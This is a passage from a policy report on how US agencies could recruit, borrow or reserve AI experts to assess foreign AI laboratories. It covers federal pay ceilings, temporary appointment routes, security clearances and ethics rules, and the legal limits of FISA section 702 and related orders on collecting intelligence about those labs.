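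OPM relaxed its rules on critical position pay on August 26, 2026. Agencies can now request pay up to level I ($253,100) without showing "exceptional circumstances". The OPM director can approve higher pay in writing, which previously required the president's approval. Kupor (2026) also told agencies in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* that they could reduce or end the extra pay without giving staff a right of appeal, if they had warned staff that it was temporary. Cautious engineers may therefore treat the extra pay as a bonus that could stop after any annual review.

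The highest approved salaries, up to $400,000, are for people who work on national security investments, such as projects to secure supplies of critical minerals. Trump authorised them in May 2026 for as many as 400 people. Kupor (2026), in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, said these programmes needed investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals. If OPM fills all 400 posts, they will take up half the legal maximum of 800.

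The table lists the main authorities. The pay figures are the maximum basic pay an agency can offer, and most staff earn less.

| Authority | Legal basis | Who may use it | What it removes | Length of appointment | Pay ceiling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire for AI jobs | 5 U.S.C. 3304 | Agencies with competitive-service posts | Ranking, veterans' preference, rule of three | Permanent or fixed | $197,200 |
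| CIA system | CIA Act of 1949 | CIA | Competitive hiring rules | Usually permanent | $197,200 under special technical rates |
| Defence intelligence system | 10 U.S.C. 1601–1614 | NSA, NGA and others | Most laws on appointments and pay | Usually permanent | $197,200 under special technical rates; up to $292,300 for named NSA cyber staff |
| Cyber Excepted Service | 10 U.S.C. 1599f | Cyber Command and supporting bodies | Most laws on appointments and pay | Permanent or fixed; three years' probation | Probably $379,650 |
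| Highly qualified experts | 5 U.S.C. 9903 | Defence department | Civil service appointment rules | Five years, plus one | $228,000 plus local addition |
| Science and engineering experts | 10 U.S.C. 4092 | DARPA, Defense Innovation Unit and other defence bodies | Civil service appointment rules | Four years, usually plus two | $438,450 at five bodies; $228,000 at most others |
| Critical-position pay | 5 U.S.C. 5377 | Agencies with OPM approval | Normal pay limit only | As long as approval lasts | $253,100, or more with the OPM director's approval |

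### What a machine-learning engineer could earn

A machine-learning engineer who leaves an AI company for a government job can earn at most $197,200 on the General Schedule, and only near the top of the scale. The agency might add a 25 percent bonus, one of the incentives that Salvador and colleagues list. The highest special pay, at DARPA or the Defense Innovation Unit, is $438,450.

Companies seldom publish job offers. The best documented comparison is the pay website Levels.fyi, from which Salvador and colleagues take a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the industry. The figure relies on pay that employees report and typically includes company shares, so it is less certain than a government salary. Press reports of packages as high as $1.5 billion at Meta concern a tiny number of star researchers and say little about an ordinary engineer. With $500,000 as the benchmark,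 the comparison looks like this:

| Offer | Yearly pay | Shortfall per year | Shortfall over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ordinary salary | $197,200 | $302,800 | $1,211,200 |
| Same salary plus a 25 percent bonus | $246,500 | $253,500 | $1,014,000 |
| Critical-position pay at level I | $253,100 | $246,900 | $987,600 |
| Highest pay at DARPA or the Defense Innovation Unit | $438,450 | $61,550 | $246,200 |

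The best special pay closes about four-fifths of the gap with private-sector pay. An engineer who cared about the work might well accept the remaining difference, especially since no company can offer her access to secret intelligence. But if she wanted to analyse Chinese laboratories at the CIA, she would earn $197,200 under the special rates for technical staff, unless she got one of the few senior posts. The CIA is exempt from competitive hiring rules, but that doesn't reduce the $300,000 a year she would give up.

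At CAISI, direct hire could speed up her selection but would not raise her pay. The centre's parent department could apply for critical-position pay, but at level I this would add only $6,600 a year to the top ordinary salary with a bonus. A rate above level I would help much more, but the department would have to justify it with market data and get the OPM director's approval. At the Defense Innovation Unit, a single law removes the usual appointment rules and allows the higher salary.

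### The case for permanent staff

Advocates of permanent expertise argue that the government needs technical judgement independent of the companies it deals with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* makes this argument about the defence department, which it says will struggle to assess commercial AI without its own experts. The argument is even stronger for foreign AI. American developers and chipmakers can gain or lose billions of dollars depending on whether officials think China is catching up, so an agency needs someone who can check their advice, even though it may be honest.

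The argument also depends on the work being continuous. Analysts who have followed a foreign laboratory for years know which of its past claims were exaggerated and which secret sources proved reliable, and an engineer on a short loan has to learn this from them. Some tasks come in bursts, and the Institute for Law & AI argues for bringing in outside experts during emergencies. But it also calls permanent capacity important, so it disagrees with the advocates less than it may seem to. Its case for temporary help is much stronger for a sudden cyberattack than for routine intelligence on foreign laboratories.

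Agencies can build permanent teams only if they can recruit enough people, and the record on special pay is discouraging. In 2025, OPM had authorised critical-position pay for 65 posts in 15 agencies, but nine agencies used it, for only 25 people, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). OPM blamed undefined terms in its own regulations and the slow approval process. That is plausible, but agencies also have to fund the pay from their own budgets, and a bonus can achieve almost as much with less paperwork. Hinton (2025), in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, reminded agencies that they could use most pay incentives without OPM's approval, but that critical-position pay required it.

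If the regulations were the main obstacle to critical-position pay, the number of recipients should rise noticeably in 2027. The low figure of 25 recipients supports Trump's decision to order agencies to use the powers they already had, but it does not show that those powers would be enough. Critical-position pay covers every profession, and 25 people would be a small AI workforce even if all of them were machine-learning engineers.

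The Institute for Law & AI objects that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and probably impossible under the pay ceilings. The cost seems manageable for the intelligence agencies. Three hundred people at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year in salaries, about 0.2 percent of the $81.9 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program. The government has already accepted a similar expense for its investment staff. OPM estimates that paying all 400 of them at the maximum rate would cost $58.8 million a year more than paying them at level I. Cost is a serious objection for CAISI, because 20 engineers at $500,000 each would use up its entire budget of about $10 million.

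The pay ceilings are harder to get around. Agencies can offer permanent jobs at modest pay, and some defence bodies can offer fixed terms at high pay, but few can offer permanent jobs at high pay. The 2025 change to the Cyber Excepted Service may be an exception, though it is for cyber work. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a separate pay system for AI and data science staff in national security, exempt from the usual ceilings, and a career track that lets specialists move between jobs without losing seniority. Salvador and colleagues suggest letting each agency hire up to 20 AI specialists on the model of the defence department's highly qualified experts. That would speed up hiring but leave basic pay far below the industry median. The separate pay system looks more useful for recruiting experienced model builders, although it would need Congress to act and could cause resentment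 among colleagues who stayed on ordinary pay.

AI skills also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the most current expertise is usually in the companies that build frontier models. An engineer who left one four years ago has no first-hand experience of how it trains models today. This weakens the case for large permanent teams, particularly for work that requires the latest training methods. But some skills last longer, such as estimating computing power from a chip order or noticing that a company tested its model on questions that were in its training data. Permanent specialists could keep up better if agencies gave them powerful models and enough computing power to run their own experiments, though agencies would still sometimes need to borrow people from industry.

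### Retraining existing staff

Agencies can also teach AI to people they already employ. Novelly (2026), in *Want to join NGA?*, reported in June that an NGA leader wanted recruits with AI skills and that the agency's current employees were getting new training. The AI curriculum that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 should bring similar training to the other security agencies.

Retraining current staff avoids the slowest part of hiring, the security clearance, because they usually have one already. It also builds on knowledge that an outside engineer lacks. An NGA analyst who has spent ten years looking at Chinese industrial sites already knows what a normal substation looks like, and could learn fairly quickly to recognise the power and cooling equipment of a large data centre. With AI tools, the same analyst could search many more images.

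However, using AI and understanding how to build it are different skills. The analyst could learn to use software that finds data centres in a few weeks. Judging whether a laboratory could train a competitive model in one of them requires knowledge of chips, networks and training methods, which people usually learn by doing the work. Retraining could therefore meet most of the NGA's need for people who use AI tools, but only part of the wider need for people who can assess foreign laboratories. Companies will also be more interested in hiring the employees who learn most, and the same pay ceilings will limit what the agency can offer to keep them.

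Agencies also need to know whether the training has worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation highlights a proposal in the House's 2027 defence bill that would require people in critical purchasing jobs to demonstrate their skills, including knowledge of AI. The department could not accept a finished course or a certificate as sufficient proof. Intelligence agencies could test retrained analysts similarly, for example by asking them to assess an American model from outside evidence and then checking their answers with its developer.

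## Temporary experts, the AI reserve and what slows them down

Agencies have several ways to borrow AI experts from companies and universities for short periods. Surge capacity is the ability to bring these experts in within days or weeks and release them afterwards. A November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI compared the available routes and concluded that the United States largely lacks this ability, because even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. The report was concerned with emergencies such as the theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack that uses AI, but agencies would need many of the same people to answer an urgent question about a foreign model.

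### Loans from universities and nonprofits

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow an employee from a university, a nonprofit organisation or a federally funded research centre such as those run by MITRE and RAND. The employee must have worked there for at least 90 days. A loan can last two years, and the two sides can extend it once for up to two more. Borrowed staff can work full-time or only when the agency calls them. They can lead projects but can't supervise federal employees.

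The agency and the lender negotiate who pays the expert's salary. The agency can cover all, some or none of it, and a charity can fund the loan by giving money to the lender. A professor could therefore keep her normal salary at no cost to the government.

For-profit companies cannot lend staff in this way, including public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose) such as Anthropic. Independent researchers are also ineligible because they have no employer to lend them. The Institute for Law & AI considers the exclusion of companies the biggest weakness of these loans. However, some organisations that specialise in testing models, including the nonprofit METR, are probably eligible. An evaluator from METR might be as good as a company engineer at finding out what a foreign model can do, but would probably be worse at working out how a laboratory trained it.

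Arranging the loan of an expert usually takes three to six months, and sometimes a year. An agency has to certify that a new lender is a nonprofit, and can't do so until it has a particular person in mind. The certification is then permanent, and other agencies can rely on it. Lawyers for both sides then have to agree on terms, which could take two weeks or more if an agency was dealing with many lenders at once. Either side can end the loan at any time, so a university might recall its experts during the emergency the agency wanted them for.

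### Short appointments for company staff

Most agencies can appoint experts and consultants without a competition, regardless of who employs them. An expert can waive federal pay and continue to be paid by her company. Otherwise the agency pays her, up to about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates. Experts who work only when called can serve indefinitely.

Agencies can't use these appointments for work that their regular employees do, or to cover staff shortages. An agency with three analysts studying Chinese AI laboratories can't appoint an expert as a fourth during a crisis, but it could appoint her to advise on a training technique that none of the three understands. Someone has to check that the job stays within these limits, and agencies have had little practice at this. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021, and its inspector general found that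 it had no documented process for finding candidates, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Schedule A is a list of jobs that OPM has exempted from the usual competitive examination. One category covers any "critical hiring need", but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. Another lets agencies hire university teachers for up to 130 working days a year, and a third covers exchange programmes with industry for up to four years. Most of the categories that suit AI experts are open to company staff. Unlike expert appointments, they generally allow work that regular employees also do. The agency has to pay the salary, because Schedule A has no arrangement for sharing costs or waiving pay.

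OPM can add a category to Schedule A without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies fairly quickly. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this if Congress does not pass a new hiring law for such emergencies. The institute thinks an agency could conceivably make a critical-need appointment in days or a couple of weeks, although Schedule A hiring normally takes weeks or months.

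### Special government employees and contractors

A special government employee is someone whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The agency still has to appoint the person by a route such as Schedule A, because the term describes a status rather than a way of being hired. The main advantage of the status is that the person can receive a federal salary and a company salary for the same day, while regular federal employees usually cannot accept pay from anyone else for government work. Some of the other ethics rules are also looser.

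Agencies can appoint as many special government employees as they like. Between 2005 and 2014 they had about 2,000 in an average year, not counting members of federal boards. The status became much better known and drew heavy ethics scrutiny in 2025, when Elon Musk held it while leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive.

Contractors remain employees of a private organisation. The agency pays that organisation, which pays the worker, so the federal salary tables and most of the ethics rules for federal employees don't apply. An agency can also sign contracts with several suppliers in advance and order work as needed. It can place these orders quickly, but setting up the contracts takes a long time. The Institute for Law & AI suggests adding crisis clauses to future contracts and keeping some experts on retainer.

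| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Agency, lender or both | Closed to company staff |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | Agency, or the outside employer if the expert waives federal pay | No work that regular employees do |
| Schedule A | Depends on the category; company staff in most | Agency | 60 days a year for a critical need, longer in other categories |
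| Special government employee (a status added to an appointment) | Anyone expected to serve 130 days a year or less | Agency, and the outside employer can keep paying too | Needs a separate appointment |
| Contractor | Staff of the contracted organisation | Agency pays the organisation | Slow unless a contract already exists |

### Tech Force and the Senate's fellowship

OPM runs the US Tech Force, which brings engineers into agencies for two years. Its goal was 1,000 recruits by the end of 2026, and about 500 had started by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The programme can add useful staff, but it doesn't provide surge capacity, because agencies can't call up its members for just a fortnight. Two years is also short for secret work, since a recruit whose clearance took a year would have only one year left to use it.

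The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would send people in the opposite direction, through a technology fellowship named after the former senator Ben Sasse. Intelligence employees could work at technology companies and then bring what they had learned back to their agencies, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Five agencies could each choose two fellows a year, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. Afterwards, fellows would have to serve for twice the length of the fellowship or repay its cost.

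Ten fellows a year is a small number, but the idea suits intelligence work on foreign AI well. An analyst who has followed a Chinese laboratory for years could spend a year watching an American one train a model and return with a better sense of what is difficult about it. The main risk is that she would like the company, or its salaries, enough to leave government as soon as her required service ended.

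### The AI reserve

The idea of a civilian technology reserve is older than Trump's order. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. Members of Congress introduced bills to establish it, but none passed. The Institute for Law & AI revived the idea in its 2025 report, calling for a group of experts from different sectors who would get their clearances in advance, train together and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This was the only one of the report's six recommendations that the institute thought might be enough on its own.

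Seven months later, Trump ordered an AI National Security Strategic Reserve in section 5(b) of NSPM-11. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes the reserve as a way to use private-sector talent. The order's term, "non-governmental AI talent", would also cover professors and nonprofit researchers. Trump gave the job to OPM, working with the Department of Homeland Security. OPM was not among the four possible homes the institute had suggested. It knows the hiring rules better than any other agency, but it does not handle AI emergencies, so other agencies will have to tell it what skills they need.

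The order gave OPM until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, a requirement that a few planning meetings would probably satisfy. There is no public sign that OPM had recruited anyone by then, and two months later it was still preparing to advertise. On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website at scout.gov. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, as Wolfram (2026) recounts in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected Trump's order.

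According to the draft, members would keep their jobs and advise the defence department in emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would probably become special government employees. Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. OPM was still working with ethics officials on the rules for conflicts of interest.

If applicants must already hold a clearance, OPM will avoid the slowest step in hiring but exclude many of the people it most needs. Employees of defence contractors and federally funded research centres are much more likely to have clearances than engineers who train frontier models, so OPM could end up with a reserve of people the government already knows how to reach. It could avoid this by sponsoring clearances for promising applicants, although the first of them might not be ready until late 2027.

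The plan also seems to lack the job protection that the institute recommended. A military reservist has a legal right to return to her job. Trump's memorandum creates no such right for AI experts, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to create one. Until then, a company could refuse to release an engineer or make clear that her absence would harm her career.

Earlier efforts to bring in AI experts have also struggled to last. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some later resigned or accepted the Trump administration's buyout offer. In March 2025, the department disbanded its advisory board of AI company leaders and academics. Siskind's (2026) article on Trump's order, in *China's Sputnik moment*, had as its headline the question of whether his reserve would succeed where the last one stalled.

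### Clearances, citizenship and shares

Getting a security clearance usually takes longer than being appointed. Even a Secret clearance typically took several months in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the highest clearances could take over a year. Much intelligence on foreign laboratories probably requires the highest clearance, because reports based on intercepted messages or human sources can reveal how an agency got the information. The institute recommends hiring more investigators and granting more interim clearances, which let people start some secret work before the full investigation ends. It also wants agencies to accept each other's clearances more readily, which would help people who already have one.

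Only US citizens can get the clearances that such work often requires, which rules out a large share of the country's AI experts. Non-citizens received 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures that the institute cites. The share is probably different among experienced engineers, some of whom have since become citizens, but frontier companies employ many foreign nationals. One Schedule A category allows agencies to hire non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen, but it doesn't remove the need for a clearance, so it mostly helps with unclassified work.

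Past drug use can lead to the refusal of a security clearance, and some people don't apply because they expect to be refused. The institute thinks this is a particular problem in places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. In December 2021 the DNI told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself. This helps someone who stopped years ago, but an engineer who used marijuana last summer still doesn't know how long to wait before applying. The institute suggests that agencies agree on shorter periods during which past use counts against applicants, and give more waivers to low-risk applicants with critical skills.

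The conflict-of-interest rules are hardest on people from successful companies. A criminal law bars federal employees, including special government employees, from working on matters that could directly affect the value of their own investments, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. AI companies give engineers much of their pay in shares, which they receive over several years. Under the ethics rules, these shares can create a conflict as soon as the company promises them. An engineer usually can't sell shares she hasn't yet received, so she would have to give them up, get a waiver or stay out of the matter. Few people would give up several years' worth of shares for a few weeks of government work. After leaving government, the engineer may also face limits on helping her company with matters she handled there.

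These rules have a good purpose. An engineer with $2 million in shares in an American AI company would gain if the government restricted a Chinese competitor, so it is reasonable to ask whether she should help write the assessment. But she may know more than anyone in government about how the competitor trained its model.

### An engineer in ten days

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is much better than American analysts thought its chips would allow. An intelligence agency has intercepted messages that mention a new training method. The agency has to brief the White House in ten days and wants an engineer who has trained frontier models to judge whether the method could explain the result. Its candidate is a US citizen who works for a for-profit AI company. She has never had a clearance, she used marijuana a year ago, and most of her wealth is in her employer's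 shares.

The agency can't borrow her under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because her employer is a for-profit company. It could ask a nonprofit for someone similar. If it had never borrowed from that nonprofit before, its lawyers might spend most of the ten days certifying the nonprofit and preparing the agreement, and the researcher would then need a clearance.

The agency could appoint her as an expert. Its lawyers would ask what work she would do, and "assess a Chinese model" would be a bad answer if the agency's analysts already did that. "Advise on whether this training method would work" would be better, provided no regular employee could do it. Reviewers might approve that within a week if their director made it a priority. She could waive federal pay and keep her company salary. Even with the appointment ready, she couldn't yet read the intercepted messages.

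A critical-need appointment under Schedule A would give the lawyers less to argue about, because her duties could overlap with the analysts', and the 30-day limit would be long enough. If the agency also made her a special government employee, she could keep her company salary while receiving federal pay. An ethics official would have to decide whether her shares disqualified her. That would be hard to settle in a few days, because the report might influence export controls that affected her employer's competitors. Even with a waiver, she would not have a security clearance.

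If the agency already had a contract with her company that covered urgent advice, it could order her help almost immediately and avoid most of the ethics review, but it would still have to keep the secret material from her. Without such a contract, negotiating one would probably take longer than ten days. The Tech Force recruits for two-year terms and the reserve has not opened, so neither could help.

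An interim clearance would be her best chance of seeing the messages, but ten days is little time even for preliminary checks, and officials might wait for the full investigation because of her recent marijuana use. Agencies with their own personnel systems, such as the CIA, would have the same problem.

The agency could get some of what it wanted by dividing the work. The model's weights are public, so the engineer could test the model at her own desk without a clearance. She could measure how it behaved, look for signs of distillation and estimate from its design how much compute its training required. Analysts with clearances could then compare her findings with the messages. They would have to be careful what they asked her, because a question about one unusual training method would suggest that the agency had learned of it. They could instead show the messages to a national laboratory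 scientist who already had a clearance but might never have trained a model of this size.

If the engineer had joined a reserve a year earlier, investigators would already have finished checking her background and ethics officials would have a list of her shares. On the day of the request, they would only need to decide whether she could work on this particular company. She might be reading the messages within two or three days, if her employer agreed to release her temporarily. It might refuse, because it would probably want its best engineers to study the Chinese model too.

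### Can a reserve stand in for permanent staff?

Reserve members would keep their knowledge current at their employers' expense. The government would pay them only for the days it needed them, if it paid them at all.

A reserve of this kind would add far more in an emergency than in routine work. Suppose it has 100 members who each serve 20 days a year, and a full-time employee works 230 days. The reserve provides 2,000 days a year, about as much as nine full-time employees. If every member served the 130 days that a special government employee is allowed, the total would equal about 57 full-time employees, but few companies would lend an engineer for half the year. In a two-week emergency, however, the 100 members could supply 1,000 working days, compared with 90 from nine permanent staff.

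A reserve also needs permanent staff to notice when a foreign model is surprising, decide which expertise is missing and choose whom to call. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists. It also warned that agencies could compete for the same few people in a crisis because they don't tell each other whom they are recruiting. A list of 100 names doesn't solve either problem. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Washington Sun that the government needed more than a "band aid" of outside advisers, as Wolfram reports. Meanwhile, the administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of permanent federal jobs, and more than a thousand people have left its main cybersecurity agency.

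A reserve could also give companies more influence over the agencies their staff advise. Even if every adviser is honest, an agency with no experts of its own will form a view that depends on whom it happened to call. When companies pay the advisers' salaries, officials have less reason to ask whether the advisers should be there, because they cost the government nothing.

Officials whom Wolfram cites say OPM's answer is that members would never advise on matters connected with their own employers. That rule works well for questions about contracts but badly for foreign AI, because almost every frontier company competes with the Chinese laboratories that an agency would want to understand. If OPM applied the rule strictly, most of the best-informed members could not help with the subject, but applying it only to matters that named a member's employer would miss many conflicts of interest.

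Reserve members can also take knowledge from an agency back to their employers. A member who reads a secret report on a Chinese training method can't forget it when she returns to her regular job, even if she never mentions it to a colleague. A reserve could accidentally give American companies some of the commercial advantage that US rules forbid agencies to seek for them. Companies may also be reluctant to report a security breach to an agency if their competitors' engineers are working there.

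Conflicts of interest may affect the people who run these programmes as well as those who join them. *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, published by the watchdog group CREW in August 2026, called for an inquiry into Kupor's financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. The complaint is only an allegation. But Kupor's office is also writing the reserve's conflict-of-interest rules, and barring members from advising on their own employers would not cover an official's investments.

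Officials could reduce the risk by separately asking reserve members from competing companies the same question. They could also consult a university or nonprofit researcher with no shares in the industry, and record each adviser's financial interests in the finished report. Permanent analysts would still have to write the conclusion and know enough to reject bad advice. An agency without such analysts would have trouble telling whether its advisers were right, but even five would let it use a reserve fairly safely.

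## The law on collecting intelligence about foreign AI

In NSPM-11 Trump told agencies what to look for, but the rules for collecting intelligence come mainly from the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333 of 1981. Agencies are fairly free to study a foreign laboratory from abroad, but face much tighter limits when the evidence is in the United States or concerns Americans. Those limits could often apply to evidence about foreign AI, because a laboratory in Beijing may rent American computers, use American email services and employ people in California.

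### Why a private laboratory can be a target

The National Security Act defines foreign intelligence, in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 3003* (2023), as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism. Z.ai is a foreign organisation and its engineers in Beijing are foreign persons. An analyst can therefore write a report on the company's chips without showing that Z.ai belongs to or works for the Chinese government.

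*Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Reagan signed and later presidents amended, authorises most collection abroad. Its definition of foreign intelligence is almost the same, and it expressly allows agencies to collect intelligence about corporations. An agency that studies a foreign company with satellites, human sources or interception equipment outside the United States generally doesn't need a court's approval.

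FISA uses a narrower term, "foreign power". To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must usually show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The U.S. Code lists what counts as a foreign power, including foreign governments, foreign political organisations, terrorist groups and entities that a foreign government directs and controls. A company that answers only to its shareholders is not on the list. The CIA may therefore report on a laboratory that the government could not properly wiretap under FISA. The status of some Chinese laboratories is open to dispute, because having a state investor or a legal duty to help the security services is not the same as being controlled by the state.

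### Who counts as a US person

Under Executive Order 12333, a US person is an American citizen, a permanent resident, a group made up substantially of such people, or a company incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls that company. An American engineer at a laboratory in Shanghai is therefore a US person, while a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco does not become one until they receive a green card. If a private Chinese laboratory sets up a subsidiary in Delaware, the subsidiary is a US person even though its parent is not.

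Agencies may collect information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The procedures must allow agencies to collect public information, information that the person agrees to share, and foreign intelligence, among other things. Agencies must use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States and against US persons anywhere. The FBI leads collection inside the country. Other agencies can collect there to obtain significant foreign intelligence, but not to learn about Americans' domestic activities. The CIA can't carry out electronic surveillance inside the country except for training, testing and countering hostile surveillance.

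An analyst may find these rules frustrating, because an American who used to work at a Chinese laboratory could know more about it than anyone else the agency can reach. The agency can ask for her help, but it can't collect intelligence on her the way it can on her former colleagues in Beijing.

### Section 702 and its expiry

In 1978 Congress left foreigners abroad outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). By 2008 many intelligence targets overseas were sending messages through internet companies based in the United States (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). Congress added section 702 to FISA that year to let agencies obtain those messages without a separate court order for each person.

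Each year, the Attorney General and the DNI write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect. The court can approve it for up to a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Agencies then choose the targets themselves, usually by email address or phone number, and direct American providers to hand over the communications. Each target must be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the DNI's office estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

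Section 702 is well suited to collecting intelligence on private laboratories because a target does not have to be a foreign power or an agent of one. But the agency must be seeking what FISA calls foreign intelligence information. This includes information related to protecting the United States from attack, and information about a foreign country that relates to American defence or foreign affairs. Under *50 USC 1801*, information about a US person must be "necessary" for those purposes. A Chinese laboratory's work on hacking tools would easily qualify, while its plans for a shopping assistant probably would not. The certification also sets the scope of the year's collection. The current one is secret, so it is unclear whether it covers AI companies.

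| Route | Who approves it | Can agencies use it against a private laboratory abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333, mostly outside the United States | The agency, under the Attorney General's rules where US persons are involved | Yes |
| Ordinary FISA order, inside the United States | The surveillance court, for each target | Only if the laboratory counts as a foreign power or its agent |
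| Section 702, through American providers | The surveillance court, once a year for the whole programme | Yes, if the certification covers the subject |
| Public or bought information | No court | Yes |

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but agencies are still collecting under it. The law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides have said the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification will end on March 17, 2027.

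Until then, American providers must obey the government's directives and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. A provider could challenge a directive in court, and some lawmakers worry that companies would stop handing over data during the case. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides of the debate expect such challenges to fail eventually. In 2008, the court held that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law were still binding after that law had expired.

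Congress has not agreed to renew section 702. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed in the spring, when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting DNI, but later partly recovered. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. In November the DNI, the Attorney General and the CIA director also asked Congress to restore it. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether to include section 702 in the annual defence bill.

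If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the certification ends. It could probably get one for a Chinese general, though the paperwork would take time. It might not be able to get one for an engineer at a private laboratory, because it would have to show that the engineer or the laboratory was working for a foreign power. The Attorney General can approve some surveillance without a court, but only of channels that only foreign powers use or property that they openly control. The government could therefore lose more intelligence on foreign AI than on foreign armies.

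It is unclear how much intelligence on foreign AI agencies would lose without section 702. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on information from section 702, but that figure covers every subject. Agencies could still intercept messages abroad under Executive Order 12333. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and other ways of collecting on them. They also asked it to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

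The dispute in Congress is mainly about Americans, whose messages agencies also collect when they write to a target. If an engineer at Stanford emails a friend at a targeted laboratory, the government could store her messages in a database that the FBI can search for her name without a warrant. The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the true number might be much higher because the FBI had failed to track all its searches.

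In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that such searches require a warrant unless an exception applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case was on appeal in March 2026. *Section 702*, from the think tank CSIS, argues instead that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, and notes that the surveillance court has agreed four times. A warrant rule would apply only to searches for Americans, so it would help the engineer at Stanford but not her friend.

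### The ban on commercial espionage

President Biden's Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), bars agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage" to American companies and industries. They may collect the same information to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. A Chinese laboratory's unpublished training method is a trade secret, but the NSA can lawfully intercept a description of it if the purpose is to judge what the laboratory could do for the Chinese military.

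Biden also limited signals intelligence to 12 objectives. One covers foreign governments and the bodies they control. Another covers foreign organisations that pose a current or potential threat to national security, and is the most likely basis for intercepting a private laboratory's messages. The Brazilian X-ray app that Trump may have made a priority in NSPM-11 would almost certainly not qualify as such a threat. Before the DNI presents his list of priorities to the president, his civil liberties officer must assess whether each one fits the objectives. The officer can't veto a priority, but if the DNI disagrees with the assessment, he must give it to the president.

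The ban applies to signals intelligence, so it doesn't by itself stop a CIA officer from recruiting a foreign engineer to supply trade secrets. A president can also change it without asking Congress. One reason to keep it is that Executive Order 14086 supports the agreement under which companies send personal data from the European Union to the United States. *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), a September staff report from the federal privacy oversight board (PCLOB), examined how agencies had carried out the order. The staff found that they had done so properly, according to MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025). Even so, Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that European officials worry American commitments are less solid than they were.

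AI makes it hard to separate security from commerce. The defence department gets its most capable models from companies that compete with Chinese laboratories. If American security depends on those companies staying ahead, almost anything that helps them could count as protecting national security, and the exception could permit most of what the rule forbids.

If the NSA learns from intercepted messages how a Chinese laboratory halved the compute it needs for a training run, it can tell the officials who set export controls, because limits on chips may now be less effective than they thought. If the messages also show that the laboratory is trying to steal American model weights, the government can warn the companies at risk. It can do both without revealing the method. But the defence department might want a supplier to use the method in a military model, and the supplier would then find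 it hard not to draw on it when building its next commercial model.

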